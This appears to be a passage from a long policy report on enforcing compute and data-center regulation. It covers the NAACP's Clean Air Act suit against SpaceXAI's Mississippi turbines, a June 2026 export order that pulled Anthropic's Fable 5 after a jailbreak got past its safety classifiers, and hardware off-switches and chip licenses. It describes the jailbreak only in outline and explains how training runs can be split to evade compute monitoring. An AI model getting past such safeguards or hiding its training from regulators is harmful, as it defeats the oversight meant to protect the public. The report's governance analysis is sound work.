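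The plaintiffs rejected the security argument. "This isn't about national security," said Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP with the Southern Environmental Law Center. She called the motion an attempt to protect rich technology companies from pollution laws. The NAACP said in *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's xAI* (2026) that under the government's theory, the company could break the law simply because the administration approved. The court records don't establish the department's motive, but the NAACP's point about the theory is fair, since the department argues in its motion that the government's decision is enough, whatever its reasons.

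### What the court has decided

Coleman had pointed out in July that the government's position was unusual. The Justice Department normally stops a private pollution suit by showing that the authorities are already "diligently prosecuting" the violation, but no authority was doing so here. The department compared its position to its power under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government. But that law expressly allows the government to dismiss such suits, and the Clean Air Act does not.

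Chief District Judge Debra Brown said in August that she intended to refuse the dismissal. The government appealed before she issued a written ruling, and the appeals court declined to pause the case. On October 19 she ruled that the government could join the lawsuit but could not end it. She wrote that Congress had given officials one way to block a citizen suit, which was to bring and diligently pursue their own. She found the national security argument irrelevant to that question.

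Four days later, the government filed a claim against the NAACP in the same lawsuit. It asked Brown to declare that the case can't continue over the government's objection (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

On October 30 Brown also refused SpaceXAI's own request to dismiss the case. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she found the turbines were not "mobile sources," even though each one sat on a trailer. She wrote that the state had "fairly notified" the company of its view, but that this view did not bind the court. She also held that the NAACP had the right to sue and that citizen suits are constitutional. *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that her ruling did not decide whether the company had broken the law.

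| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can the NAACP bring this suit? | Decided: yes |
| Can the government end it by objecting? | Decided: no, though the government has asked again |
| Are the turbines exempt as mobile sources? | Decided: no |
| Did SpaceXAI violate the Clean Air Act, and how many times? | Alleged, not decided |
| Do the turbines lack pollution controls that the law requires? | Alleged, not decided |
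| Would stopping them harm national security? | Asserted by the Defense Department, not tested in court |
| Must the turbines stop while the case continues? | Apparently no ruling on the May request |

Brown had scheduled a hearing on the injunction for August 24. Moltzen reported two months later that Brown had not ruled, and she doesn't appear to have ruled since. The turbines have therefore run for the seven months since the NAACP asked for emergency relief.

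The security argument could still succeed at that stage. A judge deciding on a preliminary injunction weighs the public interest, so Stanley's declaration would matter even though it was irrelevant in October. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted some limits that lower courts had placed on the Navy's use of sonar, because it thought the Navy's need to train outweighed the possible harm to whales. SpaceXAI's lawyers could compare their case to the Navy's more easily than lawyers for a bank or a casino could.

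The temporary turbines may also be removed before the request can stop them. SpaceXAI said in July that removing them all would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). Any of the original 27 still in place after mid-December 2026 will have stayed longer than even the state's exemption allowed. Mississippi's permit board upheld the permanent plant's permit for 41 turbines against a challenge, after a two-day hearing in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*). Once the permanent turbines are running, shutting off the last temporary ones would do little damage but also prevent little pollution.

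### Why the fine is cheaper than switching off

The NAACP asked for a fine of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, so the maximum depends on what counts as one violation. The complaint treats the plant as a single source of pollution and makes three claims against it, which might limit the fine to about $373,000 a day. If each turbine were a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day for the 27 original turbines, or $8.6 million for all 69.

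SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI removing temporary turbines from Southaven data center* (2026) puts the data center that the turbines power at $20 billion. If the company writes that off evenly over five years, the site loses about $11 million in value a day, whether or not it is running.

| What counts as a violation | Maximum fine per day | Maximum fine per year | Share of the site's daily loss of value |
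|---|---|---|---|
| Three claims against one plant | $0.37 million | $136 million | 3% |
| Each of 27 turbines | $3.4 million | $1.2 billion | 31% |
| Each of 69 turbines | $8.6 million | $3.1 billion | 78% |

The last column also shows when ignoring the law would cost the company less than complying. If the court counts 27 violations and the turbines power more than 31% of the site, the company loses less by running them and paying the maximum fine every day than by switching them off and leaving the chips idle. The 27 turbines' 495 megawatts equal about half of the computing capacity that Epoch AI counted at Colossus 2 in August. At that rough share, idle chips would cost about $5.7 million a day, compared with $3.4 million for the fine.

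Even this probably overstates the fine's effect. Epoch valued Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion in August, which would raise the daily loss of value to nearly $20 million. The company would also pay only if it lost the case, and judges rarely have to impose the maximum. Under the Clean Air Act, judges must consider a violator's good faith, and SpaceXAI has a letter from the state saying it needed no permit. They must also consider what a company gained by not complying, which would push the fine up.

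The state's penalties are much smaller. In November, Mississippi's regulators published penalties against SpaceXAI for starting construction at its Southaven data center without water permits. The company had told investors that the penalties might reach $6.1 million, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026). A $20 billion site loses that much value in about 13 hours, so the company came out ahead if building early saved it even one day.

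An injunction is a more serious threat than any of these fines, because the company can't pay to keep the turbines on. Like the NRC's order at Peach Bottom, it would work as a suspension with a clear condition for ending it. The turbines would need permits, and the cost would grow each day until they had them. The shutdown would also affect whoever had been using the chips that went idle. The Justice Department's security argument is about this remedy, which the court has been slowest to decide on.

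### Texas and sites that are not yet running

Texas could suspend 17 permits in one season because nobody yet relied on what the permits would have allowed. A state seems very unlikely to close 17 working data centers, even for a week.

The developers also lose much less from a pause than they would if a finished site sat idle. Suppose a company has spent $200 million on land and designs for a $20 billion site and pays 8% interest on that money. A pause would cost it about $44,000 a day in interest, or $4 million over three months, while three idle months at the finished site would cost about $1 billion. The pause would also delay its profits, and any chips it had already bought would lose value in storage. But a regulator that paused the project by mistake could undo most of this harm by letting it go ahead.

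The politics also change once a site opens. Coleman observes that a large project needs dozens of approvals, so any one court or official can stop it. Once the site is running, any one of them can keep it open. In the earlier example of political override, the agency, elected officials and the courts each had a 50% chance of supporting a revocation, so it succeeded one time in eight. If a new site needed approval from all three at the same odds, it would be stopped seven times in eight.

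Presidents have used this advantage against other industries. President Obama blocked the Keystone XL oil pipeline, Coleman notes, and the Trump administration cited national security when it ordered work to stop on offshore wind farms that already had permits. In Mississippi, the same administration cited national security to keep unpermitted turbines running. The government can use a security argument for or against a project, but it's much easier to use against a wind farm that doesn't yet supply anyone.

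A regulator has this advantage only if developers wait for permission. SpaceXAI had 27 turbines running before the NAACP could sue, and Mississippi alleges that the company started building at Southaven without the water permits. A company that expects the authorities to tolerate a working site has good reason to get it working quickly. A data center law would therefore need much larger penalties for unlicensed construction than Mississippi's. Schelling's advice to punish the preparatory steps applies well here, because an inspector can see foundations and power lines long before anyone installs a chip.

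A single state's refusal may also just move the site, since a developer that Texas turns away can apply elsewhere. SpaceXAI powered a data center in Tennessee from a plant in Mississippi. A federal license would stop developers from avoiding a refusal by going elsewhere in the United States.

Pausing new permits does nothing about a violation at an existing site, though, unless its owner also wants to expand. The Texas pause would not have interrupted any training runs. It also lasted a few months at most, so it is better evidence that a state can delay data centers than that it would refuse them permanently.

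### When the government will not enforce

The only serious threat to the Southaven turbines has come from private plaintiffs. Earthjustice calls such suits "an essential backstop" in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). That description is accurate here because the state had approved the turbines, the EPA had not acted, and the Justice Department had sided with the company.

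A private plaintiff changes the operator's calculation because the plaintiff doesn't have to answer for the damage a closure would cause. The NAACP won't face pressure from the Pentagon over a delayed model or from voters over lost construction jobs. New York's bank regulator had some of the same freedom in the Standard Chartered case. The suit also bypasses two of the three stages at which an operator can avoid closure, because a plaintiff who has already sued needs only the court to act.

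Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* points out that a ruling for the NAACP would mean a state agency's approval doesn't necessarily protect a company from private enforcement. This would make it less useful to win over a regulator. But it may also discourage companies from asking regulators whether they need permits, and regulators depend on those questions for information. SpaceXAI asked the responsible agency, received a clear answer in writing, and may still owe a large fine for relying on it.

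Brown's rulings may not survive an appeal. In a 2024 case about an ExxonMobil plant, eight judges of the appeals court that covers Mississippi joined an opinion warning that citizen suits could usurp the executive branch's role. Seven others disagreed, partly because the federal government supported that suit, but the government opposes the current one. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, a government win would give it a powerful tool for limiting private enforcement, potentially under other laws as well.

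The government could also take over part of such a case more easily by suing the company. The Justice Department's motion cites a ruling that the authorities' prosecution need not be "far-reaching or zealous" to block a private suit. An administration that wanted to protect an operator could bring a mild case, settle for a small fine and block at least some of the private plaintiffs' claims. The administration didn't do this for SpaceXAI, perhaps because it would have had to accuse the company of breaking the law.

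Citizen suits would be much harder to use against someone who breaks a compute cap. The NAACP could use aerial and satellite photographs to prove that the turbines existed, and a thermal camera showed that at least nine were running on one day in October 2025. Photographs can't show that a training run exceeds 10^27 operations, so private plaintiffs would need employees willing to report violations, or a law that made operators publish their usage records.

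They would also have to show that the violation had harmed them. One NAACP member, a nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines, wears earplugs at night because of the noise. An oversized training run, by contrast, may put millions of people at some risk without causing any of them an injury that a court would recognize. A competitor that had obeyed the cap might have a better claim, though it would be suing for commercial reasons.

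Congress could avoid this problem by copying the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf without showing that they were injured. An engineer who knew about an illegal training run could then bring a case and keep part of any fine. But the False Claims Act also lets the government dismiss these suits, the power that Brown refused to give it in Mississippi. If Congress left the power out of a data center law, the government would probably argue, as it did against the NAACP, that the Constitution requires the power.

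## The US order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion a month earlier. Three days after the order, the Justice Department went to court to protect the turbines of SpaceXAI, a rival AI company. Commerce lifted the order after 18 days.

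### What Amazon found

In April, Anthropic first shared a Mythos model with a small group of companies. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, and Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release to the public. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model: Mythos 5, only for trusted partners doing defensive security work, and Fable 5, for the public. Fable 5 had extra safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

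Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week and found a "jailbreak," a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the flaw to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that night and the next morning.

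The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every other model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and sided with Anthropic, though Anthropic had given her the report.

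Officials had other worries too. The government had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. One official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which would have been a reason to act even without a jailbreak.

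### Nine hours from the first deadline to the shutdown

Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release, and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company. Accounts of June 12 differ. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat," and was given no details. Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

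The written order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, "until further notice," and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not explain the danger in the letter. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

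Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid follows the same order, from persuasion to a warning with a deadline and then a sanction. But they expected a regulator to give each step time to work. If Anthropic's source is right about the 1 p.m. call, the company had 90 minutes to answer a serious accusation without knowing what it was.

### The legal power

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter. Its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can send such a letter to privately tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without a public rule. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, so the order covered foreign users in America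 and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions in the letter. One lets the government set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. This second provision is an odd basis for the order, which also barred Canadians and Germans.

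The bigger legal problem is that using a model may not be an export. A user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. BIS had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

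Commerce could answer that a foreign lab can train its own model on another model's answers, so access to the answers gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed, because skilled engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. He thought some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if someone needed them to build a cyberweapon, and he called the legal basis plausible.

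Anthropic obeyed within hours without conceding that the order was lawful. Its executives had good reason to obey before disputing it, because a willful violation of the export control law is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The same law exempts Commerce from section 558, which normally gives a license holder written notice and a chance to comply, and from section 705, which lets a court postpone an agency's action. A court can still hear a claim that the agency exceeded its powers. A data center regulator would not have these exemptions unless Congress wrote them into its statute.

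### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, and talks continued almost daily. Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organizations. The list included more than 100 organizations, all American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

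Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic says government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the original safeguards were not reckless, and the June 12 order prevented less harm than officials had feared.

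According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick's final letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also announced that it would give the government early access to its most capable future models, staff to help test them, and a share of its computing power for government research.

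The second ground that Lutnick's letter gives for reimposing the controls doesn't depend on anything Anthropic does, so the company could keep every promise and still have its models taken offline again. By contrast, Schelling wanted precise triggers, and the OCC's order against TD Bank specified deadlines and how much the bank might have to shrink.

### Why the government carried out this threat

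The damage from the sanction, D in the regulator's condition, was small here. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few customers could have rebuilt their products around it. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and its data centers kept running. Closing the $30 billion site in the earlier example for 18 days would have cost its owner about $300 million in lost hardware value, but Anthropic could use the chips that had been running Fable for other work.

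The Defense Department also had little reason to object. It had been fighting with Anthropic since February over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Three days after the order, the department announced it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*. By contrast, it would soon tell a court in Mississippi that it needed Grok.

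Anthropic could also switch the models back on as soon as Commerce agreed. If the government had misjudged the danger, it could undo most of the damage in a day. Revoking a data center's license would have been harder to undo, especially after customers and engineers had left.

Nobody inside the government was in a position to stop the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter hadn't been reviewed by other departments and didn't need to be, according to S&P Global (2026). In the earlier political override example, an operator could keep its license by winning over the agency, elected officials or a court. In June the agency and the White House agreed from the start, and the order took effect before a court could hear a challenge.

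The $965 billion valuation was investors' estimate of what the whole company was worth, but the order took only two products offline, for less than three weeks. The valuation is therefore a poor guide to how large a penalty the government was willing to impose.

### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a figure for its lost revenue. One rough market signal came from the crypto exchange Hyperliquid, where traders could bet on Anthropic's value before its planned stock market listing. The price of those contracts fell about 4% within minutes of the news but was above its earlier level a few days later, according to Oninvest. Four percent of $965 billion is about $39 billion, roughly what Amazon had spent on the New Carlisle campus by October, but this was a brief loss in a speculative market.

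FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found a similar pattern with its financial model. During the ban, its pessimistic forecast for Anthropic's value 90 days after listing was about $627 billion. This recovered to about $720 billion once Commerce lifted the controls, while the median forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. FutureSearch expected some of the risk to remain because the government could impose controls again.

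Some customers reacted more strongly than the markets did. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that the company said each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so this was a strong claim, and no judge tested it.

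Security teams complained, more convincingly, that the order also took the models away from companies that were using them to find flaws in their own code before attackers did. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the disputed capability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. One of them, Veracode co-founder Chris Wysopal, said the usual remedy was to tell the company and let it fix the problem.

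The order may also have damaged American exports. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI. An industry source told Axios, in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI. This part of D would grow with each new order, even a short one, because customers would come to expect another. A license revocation at a data center with many foreign tenants would have the same effect.

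### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order, when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to around 20 organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The administration cleared a wider launch on July 8.

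OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal. On June 2, Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. Under the order's terms, nothing in the section on early access authorized a mandatory licensing requirement.

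After the government punished Anthropic, OpenAI accepted a delay without an order. This is probably the best evidence that R, the gain in reputation, was large. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it had good relations with the White House and lost only 12 days. But when a congressman later asked Kessler what would make the next lab cooperate, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models.

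### Enforcement or a grudge?

Some observers concluded that the United States now licenses AI models. A person familiar with the events told Axios that it was "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would no longer defy the White House. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion from the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 together. The events of June 12 show that a government can be willing to act against a leading AI company. Anthropic was one of the most valuable companies in the world, and the order took its best products offline despite its objections.

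The order can also be read as the administration going after a company it disliked. Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that suited it. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon then labeled it a "supply chain risk," a label no American company had received before. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. An official said the government had no similar concerns about other companies' models, because none had reached Mythos's level. The newsletter Transformer, which thinks some licensing may be necessary, called the result "the worst version" of it because it was arbitrary, came after the fact, and had no agreed threshold. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the order amounted to the mandatory approval that the June 2 executive order had disclaimed.

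A grudge doesn't fully explain the order. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations weeks earlier, and it lifted the controls once the company had a fix. It also restricted OpenAI, whose chief executive had sat beside Trump at an international summit that month. But it made a request of OpenAI before that company's launch, and gave Anthropic an ultimatum three days after its models launched. A senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). A White House official also said the order had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute. The motive can't be determined from the public record, and both danger and dislike may have played a part.

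The motive matters for a licensing system because a threat deters a company from breaking a rule only if breaking it makes punishment more likely. In the earlier example, a 13% chance of revocation after detection was enough to stop a company from exceeding the compute cap. If the chance were 26% for companies out of favor and zero for those in favor, with equal numbers of each, the average would still be 13%, but the companies in favor could ignore the cap. They would do better to spend money on staying in favor than on compliance.

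In June there was no published limit for Anthropic to break. The episode therefore shows that q, the chance that the government acts after it becomes alarmed, can be high, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely an agency is to revoke a license for a proven violation by a company the president likes.

### Anthropic's objection

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." It said the order met none of those conditions. In an essay earlier that month, Amodei had supported a power to block models that outside testers found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism.

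Anthropic objected more specifically to the standard, arguing that every current model has some narrow jailbreaks, so a rule that one such flaw justifies withdrawal would stop all new releases. The objection is serious, though Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in making it. A compute cap would raise the same problem if the law punished any error in counting operations, because the regulator could then close almost any site and would have to choose which ones.

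By the time the controls ended, Anthropic had started working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a way to score jailbreaks. Their draft has four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique, as Anthropic describes it, would score low on added ability. With a scale like this, Commerce could have based its decision on whether to act on reasons that others could check.

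### No court ruling, and a different rule in November

Legion's lawsuit might have settled whether using a model counts as an export. But the company dropped it after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. A short sanction can escape judicial review because it often ends before a judge rules on it. The legality of the government's power remains doubtful, but companies still have to act as though the government has it.

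Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* proposes that Congress replace it with a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, accepts that the June order may have been justified and that another administration might have done the same. Members of Congress have introduced bills on the subject, including the AI Kill Switch Act.

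David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, predicted in June that the two sides would make peace and then clash again within six weeks. Commerce doesn't appear to have sent another such letter about a model. In November it restricted remote computing with a rule instead. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a license if they go into data centers that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule controls the chips rather than access to a model, so it avoids the legal question that Legion raised. It took effect on the day it was published, but it is public and applies to every company in the same position.

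## Suspending one kind of computing instead of the whole site

The Commerce Department's June order took two models offline while Anthropic's data centers kept running. A data center regulator could similarly suspend only the large training runs at a site. Inference would continue, as would cloud work such as storing files and running websites, most of which uses ordinary processors rather than AI chips. A training suspension would avoid most of the harm to bystanders that makes a full closure hard to threaten, provided that someone can tell which machines are training and make them stop.

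### What the owner would lose

Suppose the $30 billion site in the earlier example, which loses about $16.4 million in value a day, uses 40% of its chips for large training runs. If a 60-day suspension left those chips idle, the owner would lose about $390 million. A training suspension would have to last almost 600 days to deter a company with $2 billion to gain and an even chance of escaping detection, compared with 237 days for a suspension of the whole site. The chips probably wouldn't stay idle, though, because the owner could use them to serve customers.

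A training suspension is therefore a weak financial penalty, but a regulator is much more likely to impose it than to revoke the license. If the company is certain that detection will bring a 240-day training suspension and the $100 million fine, its expected cost is about $0.84 billion. That is slightly more than the $0.8 billion expected cost of the same fine with a 5% chance of revocation. A company that broke the cap to get ahead of its competitors might also lose its lead if it couldn't train for eight months.

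### A legal order checked against records

In the simplest method, which needs no new hardware, the regulator orders the operator not to run training jobs above a certain size, and auditors check the operator's records. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, found that cloud companies already collect much of what an auditor would need. They record which machines each customer rents and for how long so they can bill for them, and they track power use and traffic between machines to keep the equipment working. Customers can disguise some of the technical data by changing how their software runs, which usually slows it down, but they can hardly alter the billing records.

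An auditor needs only billing records to calculate the most computation a customer could have done, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the rental time. At a peak of 2 × 10^15 operations per second, 50,000 H100 chips could perform at most 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 30 days, about a quarter of Aguirre's 10^27 limit. The auditor could therefore clear the customer without seeing any code, unless the customer's model built on computation done elsewhere. A customer with 250,000 chips could have exceeded the limit in the same time, so the auditor would need to check what the chips actually did.

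A developer might also split a model's training between two cloud companies, so the regulator would have to combine their records. It would need to track how fast each customer was computing as well as the total, because a monthly audit might find a violation only after the model was finished. With the chips it held in late November, Colossus 2 could reach the limit in about 12 days at 34% of its peak speed, a rate that Heim and colleagues use in one of their examples.

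### Telling training from inference

Large training runs usually have a recognizable pattern. They keep tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load for weeks, the chips exchange data in regular ways, and little traffic goes to or from the internet. Heim and colleagues cite software that could tell apart AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy, after training on data from a collection of more than 3,000 jobs at MIT.

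Regulators would face a harder test than this kind of research, in which the people building the software mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool them. Even a 5% error rate would be a serious problem. If a provider ran 10,000 large jobs a year and ten of them were forbidden, the software would catch nine or ten but also flag about 500 innocent ones. A flag could therefore justify an inspection, but hardly a suspension.

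A company that wants to hide its training can split it up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the size of a computing job as a poor signal for verifying agreements between countries, because a government that controls all the chips can break a large job into smaller ones that look harmless. A company that trains its own models in its own data center could do the same. Dividing the work between distant sites is also getting easier. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that startups have trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections, though only models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

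The distinction between training and inference is also blurred, because training now includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer uses the scored attempts to adjust it. Making the attempts is inference, and on the chips it can look the same as answering customers' questions. It counts as training only because of how the developer uses the results. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a security processor to each AI chip, but acknowledges that even this would provide limited information about how people used the results after they left the protected machines.

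A regulator could avoid part of the problem by not defining training and instead forbidding any job that links more than a certain number of chips, unless the operator shows that the job is inference. France's nuclear regulator similarly made EDF show that its steel was sound. Although the rule would stop some harmless work, such as big scientific simulations, and would miss training done in small pieces, an inspector could check whether operators followed it.

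### Limits set by the cloud provider

If the company that broke the rules rents its chips, the regulator can direct the cloud provider to limit the company's computing. The provider could turn off one job, reduce the number of chips the customer can use or, in the worst case, close the account. At Abilene, Oracle could restrict how many chips OpenAI links together while leaving it enough to serve users. Heim and colleagues judge it highly feasible to cut off a customer, and providers already do this. They found it impossible to block one model without looking at the customer's code or data, so for now the limit would have to apply to the customer's chips as a whole.

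Providers could also act before a violation. Ansari describes a proposal for them to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold, without reading the customer's data. This would give the regulator the kind of early, modest step that Schelling recommended.

The method works badly when the provider has a stake in the result. At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI would police itself. At Colossus 1, it would enforce a limit on a competitor, Anthropic. Other providers might be reluctant to restrict a customer that pays them billions of dollars. A customer could also move its training to a provider in another country, if it could find enough chips there.

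### How a chip license runs out

An expiring chip license builds the limit into the hardware. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide such a system into a license, a meter that counts use, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip. The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It works like this:

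1. The chip generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the licensing authority.
2. The authority uses a secret key to sign a permission that is valid only for that number and covers a set amount of computing. Other designs cover a set amount of time.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is genuine, the chip adds the permitted amount to its allowance.
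4. The allowance falls by one with each operation.
5. At zero, the chip stops working until the owner obtains another permission.

The random number prevents an owner from using the same permission twice. Petrie would put thousands of these small circuits on every chip, each controlling a simple but necessary function. Anyone trying to break the lock would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Ten thousand circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area.

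Ansari describes a plan from the research organization RAND that would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping it completely. At that rate, Colossus 2 would need more than a year to reach the 10^27 limit.

A meter that counts time or operations restricts inference just as much as training. Counting the traffic between chips would target large training runs better, but big inference jobs produce it too. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring a license only for jobs above a computing threshold. Each chip would attach to its results a signed count of the operations used to produce them, and the next chip would add its own. The chips could then block a run that passed the threshold without a license, even if the developer had spread it over thousands of machines.

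The license's term also has to be shorter than the run the regulator wants to stop. Petrie suggests making licenses valid for several days, so that a broken connection doesn't shut down a site. If Colossus 2 needs 12 days to reach the limit and the regulator refuses to renew a three-day license, the company could do at most another quarter of the run before the license expires. A monthly license would let it finish the run.

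### Uses that never need a license

If an expired license stopped every chip, the regulator would again be threatening hospitals and banks. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose a basic set of uses that remain permitted without a license, which they compare to a "bill of rights." It could include any work on a cluster too small to be dangerous, as well as specific jobs that authorities have signed as safe, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards. A hospital could keep using a signed model after the developer's license for large training runs lapsed. If authorities signed most of the popular models, most inference chips might never need a license.

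Like a bank's living will, the list would lower D before any dispute began. It would also protect against accidents. In Petrie's off-switch design, a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so after a blackout every machine would need new permission to do anything not on the list.

The list would be hard to correct, however. An owner could decline to install a new version of the list, so a loophole might last as long as the chip. A model that looked safe when officials signed it might turn out to be dangerous. Developers could also use permitted inference to produce training data. Approvals that expired after a year would reduce these risks but give essential services less certainty. Developers update their models often, so the authority would have to sign new versions quickly or leave hospitals on old ones.

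### Who has to act when a license expires

Petrie and colleagues argue that expiry is the only reliable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner can block any shutdown signal. The owner gains nothing by blocking a renewal.

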